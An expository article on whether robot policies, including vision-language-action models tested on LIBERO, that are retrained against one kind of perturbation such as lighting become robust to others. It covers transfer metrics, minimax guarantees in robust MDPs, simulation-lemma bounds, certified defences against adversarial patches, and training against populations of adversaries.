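# Whether robot policies retrained against one kind of perturbation withstand other kinds

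## How robot policies are retrained on found failures, and what counts as an unseen perturbation

A robot policy is a learned function that maps what a robot senses, and any instruction it receives, to actions. Policies typically learn in simulation or from recorded demonstrations, and they can fail when conditions differ slightly from those in training, such as when a lamp or cup has moved or someone bumps the robot. A common remedy is adversarial retraining, in which researchers search for changes that make the policy fail, then train it further on those changes.

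It is easy to check whether a retrained policy handles the perturbations used in retraining better than before, but much less clear whether it will handle other kinds better. Training against pushes does not directly teach a policy to handle glare, although the policy might learn slower or more careful movements that help with both. Published results are hard to compare because researchers define "unseen" perturbations differently, and because success rates can rise after retraining for reasons unrelated to robustness.

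### Policies, returns and perturbation sets

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simulated set of tabletop manipulation tasks for studying robots that learn one skill after another. It has since become a common test for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. VLA researchers usually report four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. In one Spatial task, a robot arm has to pick up one of two identical bowls, identified only by the written instruction (the one next to the plate, say), and put it on a plate. *PAIR* (2026), for example, gives each task 50 attempts, so 500 per suite. *APT* (2026) points out that ordinary LIBERO mostly measures whether a policy can do its tasks under the conditions it trained on. An ordinary LIBERO score is therefore a measure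 of clean performance, meaning success with no perturbation.

In the notation of Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a policy π(a | x) gives the probability of action a when the robot observes x. Its score is the expected return,

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later ones. LIBERO uses a very plain reward: 1 when the bowl is on the plate, 0 before that, and the episode ends at the 1. Without discounting, the return of an attempt is then 1 or 0, and the expected return is just the success rate.

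A perturbation family is one kind of change, such as lighting. A perturbation set is narrower and specifies exactly which changes are allowed in training or testing, including their size limits. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) light the LIBERO table with a spotlight. They fix its horizontal position and aim it at the middle of the workspace, but vary its colour (hue, saturation and brightness), intensity, beam angle and height, which ranges from 0.5 to 3.0 in the simulator's units. Each complete setting of the spotlight is one member of the set. A spotlight at height 4 would belong to the lighting family but fall outside the set.

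J(π, ω) is the expected return of policy π when perturbation ω is present, and Ω is the set of perturbations considered. The robust value of a policy is its lowest J(π, ω) over all ω in Ω, and the minimax objective is to choose the policy with the highest robust value. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead defines robustness as the average return over Ω, so two papers could test the same perturbations and both report "robustness" when one measures the worst case and the other the average.

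The boundaries between families of perturbation are partly a matter of convention. Guo and colleagues count 17 kinds of perturbation: five in the robot's actions, six in its observations, three in the environment and three in the instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), an extension of LIBERO, has seven categories (camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, instruction wording, lighting, background, sensor noise and object layout). Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead sorts by which part of the decision process changes. This would separate a push, which alters what happens after an action, from glare, which alters what the robot observes. A policy that trained on lamp colour and then meets a new lamp position faces an unseen family under a fine division but a familiar one under a coarse division. No single division is correct, so a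 paper should state which one it uses before reporting results on transfer.

### The retraining loop

Retraining begins with choosing a set of perturbations that leave the task possible. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes each scene by 25 numbers, which cover object positions, camera pose, light position, table colour and the colour of reflections. Some combinations contradict the instruction, for example by putting "the bowl next to the plate" at the far end of the table. A small optimisation program then moves the objects as little as possible to make the description true. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) perturbs the object's shape and allows only deformations that a real object could plausibly have.

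Next comes the search. Where researchers can differentiate some loss with respect to the perturbation, they can follow the gradient uphill. Physics simulators often supply no such gradient, and then the search has to try candidates and score them:

- Watanabe and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the lamp settings tried so far and uses it to propose the next one.
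- Zhao and colleagues draw scenes in batches of eight from a bell-shaped distribution and shift the distribution towards scenes with high scores.
- Goel and colleagues keep a population of deformed shapes, discard those the robot handles well, and perturb the rest again.
- A search can also be a second learned policy that picks disturbances moment by moment, as in the attacks on a walking robot by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*.

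The failures a search finds depend as much on how it scores them as on the search method. Watanabe and colleagues reward lamp settings that send the gripper far from its undisturbed path, with an extra term for failing the task, so their search favours large misses over near ones. Zhao and colleagues score a scene by its failure rate over four attempts, but give zero to a scene where all four fail, because they need at least one success to train on. Scenes where the original policy failed all four attempts therefore contribute nothing to the retraining, and some of these may be the scenes a tester would care about.

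The policy is then retrained on the failures found. Goel and colleagues apply reinforcement learning on the failure-inducing shape. Zhao and colleagues train the VLA to imitate its own shortest successful attempt in each difficult scene, and they add 10% of the original training data. They include the old data because a network trained only on new cases tends to lose what it could do before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. How much old data to keep is a matter of judgement. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) samples original demonstrations and corrective experience one to one. It also creates several variations of each observed failure by moving the robot and the objects in the simulator while keeping the same kind of mistake.

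After that the loop can start again, since the retrained policy will have weaknesses of its own. *SPHINX* (2026), which concerns self-driving cars, gives the step compactly:

θ⁺ = Update(θ; D_orig ∪ D_gen).

Here θ is the policy's parameters, D_orig is the original data and D_gen is the data from generated scenarios. The next search runs against the retrained policy, θ⁺. *RoboCoEvo* keeps the corrective data from all earlier rounds, while Zhao and colleagues search and fine-tune only once. After a single round, the corrective data covers only weaknesses found in the original policy.

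It matters whether an attack was made before or after the policy was retrained. Researchers optimise a fixed attack against the original policy, then replay it against the retrained one. For an adaptive attack, they repeat the optimisation against the retrained policy. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who knows the defence and is restricted only by the agreed limits on the perturbation. Its method for combining several attacks is easy to apply to robots. A starting layout counts as a success only if the policy succeeds there under every attack, and the success rate is the average over layouts. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) adds that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because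 each defence needs an attack tuned to it.

When a retrained robot arm succeeds under the lamp setting that was worst for it before retraining, it has passed a fixed test. A different setting in the same set may now be its worst, and only a new search would find it.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

"Unseen" can mean a larger perturbation of the family used in training, such as a lamp brighter than the training limits allowed or a camera shifted further. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) allows such comparisons by testing each perturbation at three severities. When the test set contains the whole training set plus more, the robust value over the larger set cannot be higher than over the smaller one, because the larger set still includes every bad case in the smaller one. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, use this relation to define an unforeseen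 adversary for image classifiers. Containment alone doesn't determine how much lower the value falls.

A perturbation can also count as "unseen" when a new search method finds it in the same set. The allowed lamp settings and the policy's robust value are unchanged, but the new search may find failures that the first one missed. If the first search had found the worst members of the set, and retraining had raised the return on all of them, a second search would find no terrible failures. New failures are therefore evidence that the first search was incomplete or that training did not fully work, and they give little evidence about whether robustness extends to other families. Zhao and colleagues make this comparison with three searches over their 25 numbers: one draws at random, one only maximises failure, and one also rewards scenes for differing from each other. They hold back a fifth of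 the scenes from each search and test every retrained VLA on all three held-back groups. Each search ran against the original VLA, so these are fixed attacks.

Finally, the test can use a different family of perturbations. For example, an arm trained under odd lighting might be tested with the bowl moved ten centimetres to the left. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, so no inequality connects the two robust values, and retraining could raise, lower or not change the success rate on the new family. The sizes are also hard to compare, because lamp brightness and bowl displacement have no common unit. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) deals with the same difficulty in image classification. It trains models against each of five types of image change, over a range of sizes, and tests every model against every type. At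 the small end of each range, a model trained against the change should be about as accurate as one trained on ordinary images, and at the large end, the change should greatly reduce accuracy even after training, or confuse people. A robot version might pick lamp settings and bowl positions that reduce the original policy to about the same success rate.

Image researchers have for years failed to distinguish between these meanings. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, used "unforeseen" for attacks that a model had not encountered in training. Dai and colleagues found that later papers applied the word to larger versions of the training attack, and to attacks that were absent from training but no stronger. In one case, the training perturbations already included a large portion of the test perturbations, so a good score there is not very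 surprising.

Pooling results for larger perturbations, new searches and new families into one "unseen" score hides which of them broke the policy, and each failure calls for a different repair. If larger perturbations break the policy, one can widen the training limits. If a new search breaks it, the old search was too weak or stopped too early, and one can strengthen it or run it longer. If a new family breaks it, neither of those repairs is likely to help much, and the training has to cover other kinds of perturbation. Pooling can also hide a lack of improvement on new families. In an invented example, a policy that gains 30 points under larger perturbations, 30 under a new search and none on a new family has an average gain of 20 points.

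### Measuring transfer

Transfer is the gain under perturbations that the retraining did not use, relative to the same policy before retraining. If S(π, Ω) is the success rate of policy π when tests draw on the set Ω, and π⁺ is the retrained policy, then

transfer to Ω = S(π⁺, Ω) − S(π, Ω).

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call the same difference relative robustness in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. The figure from before retraining has to come from fresh attempts at the scenes where the search found failures. Some of those failures were bad luck, so even an unchanged policy will tend to do better there the second time.

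The transfer ratio is the gain on the unseen perturbation family divided by the gain on the trained one. All numbers in the following table are invented.

| Success rate (invented) | Before retraining | After adversarial retraining | After domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 90% | 88% | 90% |
| Trained family (lighting) | 40% | 80% | 65% |
| Unseen family (object placement) | 40% | 50% | 48% |

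Adversarial retraining against lighting changes gains 40 points on lighting and 10 on placement, a ratio of 10/40 = 0.25, which means a quarter of the improvement carried over to placement. A ratio of zero would mean that none did. If performance on lighting improved, a negative ratio would mean that the retraining made the arm worse at handling displaced bowls.

The ratio is convenient, but it becomes erratic when the gain on the trained family is small, and it understates transfer if the policy already did so well on the unseen family that it had little room to improve. Sampling noise is also a problem. With 50 independent attempts per policy, a rise in success rate from 40% to 50% has a standard error of about ten points, so the whole effect could be due to chance. With 500 attempts per policy, the standard error is about three points.

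Clean performance has to be reported with the ratio because retraining also gives the policy more training. If the arm's success rate without perturbation had also risen from 70% to 80%, a ten-point gain on displaced bowls might show only that it had become better at picking up bowls. Taori and colleagues account for this by using a model's ordinary accuracy to predict its accuracy under shifted conditions, and crediting a method only with gains beyond that prediction. Fitting the prediction takes results from many comparable models, which robotics researchers seldom have. A simpler control is to give the original policy the same amount of extra training on its old data, as Zhao and colleagues do in their real-robot experiment. Clean performance can also fall, in which case retraining has traded some success in ordinary conditions for part of the gain under perturbation.

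The comparison also needs a domain-randomization baseline, as the last column of the table shows. Domain randomization trains a policy under randomly drawn perturbations without searching for harmful ones. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) explains that it usually aims to maximize the average return over the set of perturbations rather than the worst-case return. In the invented example, it gains 8 points on the unseen family and adversarial retraining gains 10, so the search accounts for only two points of the transfer, and variety could account for the rest. The randomized policy does worse on both families, but its ratio is 8/25 = 0.32, higher than the adversarial policy's 0.25, so comparing ratios without the success rates can favor the wrong policy.

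For a fair comparison, the random perturbations should come from the same set as the searched ones, with the same budget of attempts and the same number of training steps. Even then, how they are drawn matters. Zhao and colleagues draw their main random baseline close to the default scene and try a second that draws uniformly over the whole allowed range. Papers' labels for their methods are not always reliable. Watanabe and colleagues call their defence adversarial training and write down a minimax objective, but it is domain randomization in the sense used here, because they replace the inner search, which would take too much computation for a VLA, with uniform random draws of the image changes.

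## What a minimax guarantee covers and where it stops

It is much easier to write down a minimax objective than to solve it. An exact solution would give a real guarantee, though a narrower one than the word "robust" suggests. In symbols, the robust value of a policy π over a perturbation set Ω is

V_Ω(π) = min J(π, ω) over all ω in Ω.

If a robot arm has a robust value of 0.8 over lamp heights from 0.5 to 3.0, then its success rate is at least 80% at every height in that range. This guarantee is useful, but it depends on having found the true minimum, and it doesn't cover lamp heights outside the range.

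### Robust Markov decision processes

The theory behind such guarantees comes largely from operations research. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next after each action. In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) point out that the best policy can be very sensitive to those probabilities, and that in many practical problems people can't estimate them accurately. A policy tuned to slightly wrong estimates may do badly on the real system.

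*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) replaces each estimated transition distribution with a set of candidate distributions P(s, a) for each state s and action a. It then uses the minimax objective, with the transition probabilities as the perturbation.

To make the problem solvable, Iyengar assumes that the set is rectangular, which means that the adversary's choice of candidate in one state does not restrict its choices anywhere else. (In a rectangle, any allowed x goes with any allowed y.) The best guaranteed value V(s) from each state then satisfies a robust version of the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for planning over time:

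V(s) = max over a, min over p in P(s, a), of E_p[ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ].

The inner minimum involves only one state and one action at a time, so it is usually manageable to compute. A computer can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that some optimal policy takes the same action every time it is in a given state.

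Physical quantities are usually not rectangular, however. An arm's payload weighs the same whether the arm is up or down, but a rectangular set would let the adversary pick a heavy payload for raised positions and a light one for lowered positions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example of how much this can weaken the guarantee. Half of all attempts start in state s₀ and half in s₁, and a single unknown number p, between 0 and 1, sets the odds in both. In s₀, the sensible action earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − p and otherwise nothing. In s₁, the policy can either take a reward of 0 or gamble, gaining 1 with probability p and losing 1 otherwise. Raising p therefore lowers the expected reward in s₀ but improves the gamble in s₁. Because p is the same in both states, a policy that gambles half the time in s₁ guarantees an average reward of 1/4. If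 the adversary could choose p separately for each state, it would pick 1 in s₀ and 0 in s₁, and the best guarantee would drop to zero.

The guarantee for the enlarged set also holds for the true set, which lies inside it. But it is too pessimistic, and it may lead to a needlessly cautious policy.

Without rectangularity, the exact minimum may be infeasible to compute. Adapting an argument by Joel Goh and coauthors, Grand-Clément proves that even for one fixed policy, deciding whether the worst-case return falls below a given number can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The proof builds a process that gives a reward in only one state. The adversary therefore tries to keep the process away from that state for as long as possible, and the longest it can regularly do so is by following a tour that visits every other state once before returning. Deciding whether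 a network contains such a tour is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which has long been known to be NP-hard.

The set also has to contain the real robot's dynamics. Iyengar builds his sets from statistical confidence regions, which are estimated from data. Grand-Clément notes that the real return then reaches the guaranteed value with at least the probability that the set contains the true dynamics. If that probability is 95%, the guarantee holds with at least 95% probability. A researcher who chooses a range of lamp heights because it looks reasonable has no such probability to report.

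### Inside the set and outside it

The guarantee covers every perturbation in Ω, however it was found. V_Ω(π) is the minimum of J(π, ω) over Ω, so J(π, ω) ≥ V_Ω(π) for every ω in Ω. The perturbation could come from gradient ascent, a learned adversary, a search method not yet invented, or chance. The bound also holds for random mixtures of perturbations from Ω, because an average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it.

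The bound concerns the average over attempts, so individual attempts can still fail. It also covers a perturbation only if Ω contains everything the perturbation does over the whole attempt. For example, if every member of Ω is a lamp that stays at one height, the bound does not cover a lamp that swings between two allowed heights.

A policy's robust value implies nothing about its performance outside the perturbation set Ω, because two policies can have equal robust values and opposite results elsewhere. Suppose Ω contains displacements of an ordinary dry bowl by up to 5 cm. Policies A and B move the arm in the same way, but A grips hard and B grips lightly. If both grips hold the dry bowl equally well, the policies have the same success rate at every displacement in Ω, and therefore the same robust value. But a wet bowl would slip out of B's light grip, and A's hard grip would crush a thin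 plastic one.

| Success rate (invented) | Policy A (hard grip) | Policy B (light grip) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst displacement in Ω | 80% | 80% |
| Wet bowl, outside Ω | 80% | 0% |
| Thin plastic bowl, outside Ω | 0% | 80% |

The minimax objective over Ω scores A and B equally, so training could end with either. The construction works whenever two policies can differ in a way that has no effect inside Ω and a large effect outside it. For changes that the robot can see, it is even easier: let B copy A on every image that can occur in Ω and freeze on all others. (Some methods choose between such policies on other grounds, among them minimax regret and maximum-entropy training, which a later section covers.)

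This claim is only about what follows from the guarantee. A policy hardened against displaced bowls might well handle wet ones better, perhaps because it learned to regrasp. But showing that would require a test or a further assumption.

The usual further assumption is smoothness. Suppose that d measures the distance between perturbations, and that the return is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance:

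|J(π, ω) − J(π, ω′)| ≤ L · d(ω, ω′).

Take a perturbation ω′ outside Ω, and let ω̂ be the closest member of Ω. Then

J(π, ω′) ≥ J(π, ω̂) − L · d(ω̂, ω′) ≥ V_Ω(π) − L · dist(ω′, Ω).

The left inequality is the smoothness assumption, and the right one is the guarantee inside the set. In the lamp example, suppose the success rate changes by at most 0.2 per unit of height. A lamp at height 4 is one unit above the range, so the arm still succeeds at least 60% of the time. At height 7, the bound reaches zero and is useless.

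The main problem is L, which depends on the policy and which nobody knows in advance. Contact tends to make it large. For example, a gripper that closes a few millimetres too far to the left can miss the rim of a bowl completely. The distance is also a problem when the new perturbation belongs to another family, since lamp settings and bowl displacements have no common unit.

### How fast the guarantee decays when the dynamics change

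Altered mass, friction and load do have a common scale, because all of them act through the transition probabilities. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one into the other. Let ε be the largest such distance, over all states, between where a policy goes next in the original task and where it goes next in the changed task. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a standard result called the simulation lemma limits the change in expected return to

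γεR / (1 − γ)².

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain where this comes from. In a single step, the two versions of the task send a share ε of the probability to different next states. The discounted future reward is at most R/(1 − γ), so the mismatch reduces the expected return by at most γεR/(1 − γ). The proof then counts the same loss at every later step, with discounting, which adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

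With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If ε = 0.01, the simulation lemma allows a loss of up to 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99. A policy that scores 100 in the original task would therefore be guaranteed a score of only 1.

Much of this emptiness comes from the proof, though, and Lobel and Parr remove it. Charging 1% at every step counts some of the probability more than once. After 100 steps the old accounting has written off everything, when in fact at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the probability is still in the same place in both versions. In general the overlap after t steps is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. Adding up the losses on that basis gives

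R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which is about 49.7 for the same numbers.

No general bound can be tighter than this one, because a two-state example from Lobel and Parr reaches it exactly. In robot terms, a machine earns 1 per step while it stands and nothing after it falls. It never falls in the original task, but in the changed task it has a 1% chance of falling at each step and can't get up again, so its expected return drops from 100 to about 50.3. A change of 1% per step can therefore roughly halve the return when the policy has to survive for a long time.

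| Total-variation distance ε (γ = 0.99) | Largest loss out of 100, simulation lemma | Largest loss out of 100, tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

If a policy has a robust value of 80 over its training set, and the new dynamics are at distance 0.01 from the nearest member of that set, its guaranteed return is still about 30. The simulation lemma would guarantee no return. The loss subtracted from the robust value is the same for every policy, so in this calculation adversarial retraining helps only by raising the robust value.

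Total variation also treats small differences between robots as large ones. In a deterministic simulator, a slightly heavier payload puts the arm in a slightly different position at the next step. Each distribution places all its probability on a single position, so the distance between them is 1 however small the difference in position. Then ε = 1, and even the tight bound allows a loss of 99 out of 100. A useful guarantee across different kinds of perturbation needs more knowledge of the physics, such as the kind used in the small-gain theorem from control theory (explained in the section on mass, friction and load).

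### Why adversarial training lacks even the guarantee inside the set

The guarantee assumes the true minimum over Ω, which deep reinforcement learning does not provide. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known method that trains a simulated walker or hopper together with a second network, the adversary, which applies forces to the robot's body and receives the negative of the robot's reward. The policy improves for some iterations against a frozen adversary, then the adversary improves against the frozen policy, and so on "until convergence". The paper does not prove that the process converges.

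Suppose that at the end of training the adversary can lower the robot's return to 70. It uses only pushes that the force limits allow, so the robust value is at most 70. It could be much lower if the adversary missed a better way to trip the robot. A search for failures therefore gives an upper bound on the robust value, but a guarantee needs a lower bound. Longer searches can tighten the upper bound and justify more confidence, but they don't provide a guarantee unless they cover every push the limits allow.

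The alternating updates can also go wrong. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, try them on about the easiest problem available, a linear system with a quadratic cost and exact gradients. The state x evolves as

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Cwₜ,

where u = −Kx is the policy's control and w = −Lx is the adversary's disturbance. The cost rises with the size of the state and of the control, and a term that grows with the disturbance counts against the adversary. In one dimension, each step multiplies the state by A − BK − CL, so the system settles down only if this factor lies between −1 and 1.

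Zhang and colleagues set A = 2.7, B = −0.45 and C = −0.15. With K = −4.6 and no disturbance, the factor is 0.63, well below 1, so the system is stable. They then hold K fixed and improve the adversary in tiny steps. L keeps growing, and once it passes about 2.5, the factor exceeds 1 and the state grows without bound. The adversary's problem therefore has no solution for this K.

A better starting policy does not fix the method. With K = −6.6, the policy can withstand its worst disturbance, and the adversary converges properly to L = −2.56. But updating the policy against this frozen adversary then leads to instability, even with tiny steps. This happens because the adversary's disturbances are proportional to the state and the cost subtracts a penalty for them, so the policy can lower its measured cost without limit by letting the state grow.

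Zhang and colleagues also present a version that they prove converges to the optimal policy and stays stable throughout. The proof assumes that training starts from a policy that already withstands its worst disturbance, and that the adversary's problem is solved completely before each small policy update. To find such a starting policy, they reduce the system's H∞ norm, a measure of how strongly it can amplify a disturbance, until it falls below 1.

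These proofs don't extend to a neural network controlling a walking robot, because that system is far from linear. The counterexamples are more relevant because they show that alternating updates can fail even in one dimension with perfect gradients, so they have no general guarantee of success on harder problems.

Adversarial training still often works. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. On four of their five tasks, the average return was higher than with ordinary training, even when they tested the policies without disturbances. They also found that very large forces make learning unstable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* adds that too strong an adversary can reduce the policy's robustness. So adversarial training may produce a good policy, but the user still doesn't know the policy's robust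 value.

### A certificate for any patch that fits inside a square

Checking a policy's actions while it runs can give a different kind of guarantee. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for VLAs that face adversarial patches, which are patterns that an attacker places in the camera's view to mislead the policy. At each query, when the VLA receives new images and returns a short sequence of actions, the attacker may replace one connected region of a camera image with any pixels. The region must fit inside a square of P by P pixels, and it can move between queries.

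The defence uses a grid of square masks that blank out part of the image. The masks are larger than the patch and overlap enough that at least one hides it completely, wherever it is. If the patch is P pixels wide, each mask is M pixels wide, and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, this requires P ≤ M − s + 1. With 75-pixel masks and a 38-pixel patch, for example, the spacing can be at most 38 pixels.

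Nobody knows which mask hides the patch, so CertVLA checks the masks in pairs:

1. It applies one mask and records the actions that the VLA returns.
2. It keeps that mask in place, adds every mask in the grid in turn, and measures how much the actions change.
3. If the change stays within a tolerance every time, the robot executes the actions from step 1, and the query is certified. Otherwise CertVLA starts again with another initial mask.
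4. If no initial mask passes, the robot executes the actions that looked most consistent, and the whole attempt loses its certificate.

At least one of the masks added in step 2 must have hidden the patch, so one of the comparisons was with actions that the attacker could not influence. The executed actions are therefore close to actions the VLA would have chosen without seeing the patch. This argument doesn't depend on what the patch looks like or how the attacker designed it, so a better search method can't defeat it. However, with a grid of 64 masks, a certified query takes between 65 and 4,160 runs of the VLA.

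Lu and colleagues set the tolerance using attempts without any patch, because masks alone change the actions somewhat. They measure how much each pair of masks normally changes the actions, then set a common threshold so that a chosen share of these clean attempts should pass. In their main experiments, they allow up to half of clean attempts to fail the check. Letting more pass would require a wider tolerance, so a guarantee that an action is "close to" another would be weaker.

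The tests covered four VLAs on the four LIBERO suites, against patches and adversarial textures on object surfaces. In the table, "defended" is the success rate with the defence running, and "certified" counts only the successes in which every query passed the check.

| Average over four LIBERO suites | Patch, defended | Patch, certified | Texture, defended | Texture, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
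| OpenVLA (fine-tuned on masked images) | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π₀ | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π₀.₅ | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

The defended policies did worse in some settings than their averages suggest. On the Long suite, whose tasks have several stages, the defended success rate under texture perturbations was only 37% for OpenVLA and 40% for OpenVLA-OFT.

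In a pick-and-place task on a real arm, π₀.₅ succeeded in 90% of trials without a patch and 40% with one. The defence raised this to 60%, and half of those successes had a certificate. Each condition had only ten trials, so the improvement is two trials and could easily be chance.

The certificate applies to actions, and it implies success at the task only if every attempt whose actions stay within tolerance of patch-free ones succeeds. That is plausible for many tasks, but CertVLA does not check it. Lu and colleagues also measured the certified rates under particular attacks, so the rates are not robust values. A different patch could not get a badly wrong action certified, but it could make more queries fail the check and so reduce the number of certified attempts.

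Many ordinary changes fall outside the set. A single square can't cover two patches at opposite ends of the table. Glare across the whole image, a shifted camera, a displaced bowl, a heavier payload and a reworded instruction are not patches, so the certificate gives no information about them. A permitted patch can also outgrow the set during an attempt, because a pattern on the target object fills more of the wrist camera's view as the gripper approaches. A larger square would cover more of these cases, but when Lu and colleagues increased P with the mask size fixed, both the defended and the certified success rates fell.

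## When a different search method looks for failures in the same perturbation set

Researchers usually retrain a policy on failures that a single search method found. If that method keeps finding the same kind of failure, the policy can do well in training by learning one way to counter it. Other perturbations within the same limits may still make the policy fail, and a different search method may find them quickly.

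### Beating one opponent's habits

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, illustrate the problem with a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, which is the wrong way to lean in a south wind. It may also become unstable in still air, because it keeps compensating for a wind that is no longer there.

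A made-up formula shows how much this can cost. Let x be the robot's lean, from −1 (fully south) to 1 (fully north), and let w be 1 for a north wind and −1 for a south wind. Suppose the return is

J(x, w) = 1 − (x − w)²/4.

Leaning fully into the wind earns 1, standing upright earns 0.75 in either wind, and leaning fully the wrong way earns 0. Against an adversary that always blows from the north, the best lean is x = 1, which has a perfect return in training but a robust value of zero. Standing upright is the minimax choice, but it earns less than x = 1 against this adversary. If training continues, the adversary switches to the south, the robot switches its lean, and this cycle can repeat.

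Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train against a population of adversaries. Each adversary starts from different random weights and receives the negative of the robot's reward, and each training attempt uses one adversary chosen at random. In the wind example, suppose nine out of ten adversaries choose a north wind. The lean with the best average return is 0.8, which earns 0.99 in a north wind and only 0.19 in a south wind. Any of the nine could therefore reduce the robot's return by switching to a south wind. As they switch, the best lean moves towards upright, and it is exactly upright when five adversaries choose each direction.

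The method doesn't force the adversaries to differ. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random starting weights and training noise for variety, and they expect all the adversaries to end up the same if the policy has only one weakness. Each adversary also gets less training when the population is large.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated hopper, a half-cheetah and a four-legged ant, with adversaries that add their own commands to the policy's motor commands. New adversaries could easily exploit the policies trained against one opponent, while the population-trained policies held up. A single adversary finds only the hard examples that its current behaviour produces, though it may be good at finding them, as Pinto and colleagues had argued of theirs, which pushes on the robot's body. Vinitsky and colleagues also warn against reading much into the training score, because it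 depends on the strength of both the policy and the adversary, so a high return can mean that the adversary is weak.

A more direct test keeps some opponents out of training. Tang, Tan and Harada (2020), in *Learning Agile Locomotion via Adversarial Training*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to chase a small floating robot that tries to escape. The perturbation set is every way the escapee can move within its speed and turning limits. In the first round of training, the target stood still. After each of the first two rounds, the researchers trained eight new escapees from random weights against the current chaser, added four to the training pool and kept four for testing. They also varied how close the chaser had to get for a catch, so that some escapees learned sudden dodges and others learned wide circles.

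| Simulated chaser | Caught unseen escapees | Caught targets on winding paths |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against a pool of escapees | 98% | 97% |
| Trained against a single escapee | 51% | 65% |
| Trained on hand-placed targets (three versions) | 13–30% | 35–61% |

The single-escapee chaser failed because it had trained against an opponent that mainly dodged sideways, which it could beat by running fast. It was slightly faster than the pool-trained chaser (2.50 against 2.43 metres per second when chasing unseen escapees), but its heading was off by 0.41 radians on average, compared with 0.14, and it couldn't make sharp turns.

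The 98% still comes from an easy test. The unseen escapees used the same learning algorithm and reward as the ones in the pool, and they had practised against earlier versions of the chaser. They were therefore fixed attacks from a familiar search method. The training curves suggest that newly trained escapees would have done better, since the chaser's reward dropped before recovering each time Tang and colleagues added some. They stopped after the third round of chaser training and did not train another set of escapees against the final chaser.

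### Stronger attacks on what the robot observes

An adversary can also slightly falsify the robot's sensor readings without changing its actual position. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, point out that early adversarial training against falsified readings mostly used attacks that followed the gradient of a learned estimate of future reward. These attacks were relatively weak, and policies trained against them did not reliably withstand stronger ones.

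The stronger search comes from treating the attack as a decision problem of its own. Hold the policy π fixed. In state s, the adversary chooses a false reading ŝ from the allowed set, the policy reacts to ŝ, and the world moves on from the true state:

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a).

The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. The adversary's task is an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard planning methods can find the worst false readings exactly in a small problem. For a real controller, Zhang and colleagues train a neural network as the adversary, but they don't know whether it has found the worst readings.

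On a simulated ant and half-cheetah, an earlier strong attack had made the robots stop moving, which left them with less than a tenth of their normal reward. The new search, a learned adversary, made them run backwards and collect a large negative reward. Testing with only the earlier attack would therefore have understated how far the reward could fall. The learned adversary also lowered the reward of policies that earlier researchers had hardened by making their actions change smoothly with the readings.

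Zhang and colleagues then alternated between training the policy and training an adversary against it, a method they call ATLA. They also gave the policy a memory so that it could compare its latest reading, which might be wrong, with earlier readings and actions. In a few of the four test environments, ATLA beat the smoothness method under strong attacks, and combining the two gave the best results.

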